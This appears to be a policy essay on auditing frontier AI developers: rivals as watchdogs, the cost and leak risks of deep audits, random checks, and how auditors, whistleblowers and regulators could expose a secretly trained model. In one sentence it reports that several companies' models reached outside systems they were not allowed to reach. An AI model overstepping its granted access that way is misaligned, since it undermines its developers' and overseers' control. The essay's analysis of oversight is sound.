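AI companies are unusually well placed to judge one another. They know how much computing power a given improvement should take, they can test each other's public models, and they hire each other's staff. For example, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI's dangers, had also worked at OpenAI. A rival could probably spot an implausible published test score sooner than a government office could.

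Rivals know much less about what happens inside a competitor, since employees who change jobs usually remain bound by confidentiality agreements. They may also be reluctant to complain, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed that their models reached outside systems they weren't supposed to reach, and an accusation against one could lead to awkward questions for the rest. Bolar and Vitarine were in a similar position because both had passed off SmithKline's drug as their own.

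The accord also commits the companies to regular meetings on safety standards. These meetings could help them notice one another's weak practices, or make them more reluctant to accuse colleagues in public. Coordination also carries a legal risk. Four customers have filed a proposed class action claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown in AI development. A company's lawyers might reasonably prefer that it report suspicions about a rival to a regulator rather than to the group.

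### The case against deeper checks

Deeper audits cost more, and several million dollars a year is a small sum for OpenAI or Google but a large one for a start-up. Desai warns that requirements too expensive for small developers would leave gaps in the market. Brundage and colleagues would reserve the more demanding audits for the companies closest to the frontier, which answers most of this objection. That answer is less convincing if small companies soon build models as dangerous as today's leading ones.

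The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can fit on a few storage drives, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. At least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen. Every auditor with full access gives spies another person to bribe or hack, and an auditor who works for several companies could carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally.

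Auditors could reduce this risk by working on the company's premises, on its own monitored computers, with each auditor seeing only part of the material. Companies already accept similar arrangements when possible buyers inspect their books. Auditors could also test the weights in a sealed environment that prevents copying, but that technology is immature, so companies have a fair reason to refuse full access today. They have much less reason to refuse staff interviews or access to old test results, which would have been enough to expose Arconic.

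Suspicion can also damage cooperation. Auditors and AI companies now work together fairly closely, and the company can fix problems before the auditor publishes anything. Staff who feel like suspects may volunteer less information. Most known AI incidents look more like carelessness than fraud, and AAL-2 should catch a good deal of carelessness. These are reasonable arguments against spending the whole budget on looking for hidden chips.

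Random checks needn't be hostile if every company gets them. An auditor who always asks companies for a full list of their models isn't accusing any of them, and a similar question might have exposed the Edison machines at Theranos. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without good reason. Otherwise a company with a lot to hide could refuse access and still get a clean report.

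### How the routes depend on one another

Suppose a developer trains a dangerous model in secret and tells its auditor that no such model exists. Public testers can't access the model, and an AAL-2 auditor will miss it if the company has kept it out of the logs. An engineer who maintains the chips may well know about it, but probably can't prove what it does.

If the engineer tells the auditor, the auditor knows which records to ask for, as the French inspectors did once they had the photographs of PIP's drums. The company may still refuse, and the auditor can't compel it to answer. California's attorney general can issue a subpoena, but is unlikely to know about the model unless the engineer or the auditor reports it. But the engineer has to trust that SB 53 applies to someone who maintains chips, and the auditor may have signed a confidentiality agreement with the company.

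Giving auditors a legal right to report suspected deception to a regulator would therefore help even if audits got no deeper, as would protecting employees who answer auditors' questions truthfully. Both measures would still depend on the company's records. If the company has already deleted the logs, the attorney general may have little evidence beyond an employee's word.
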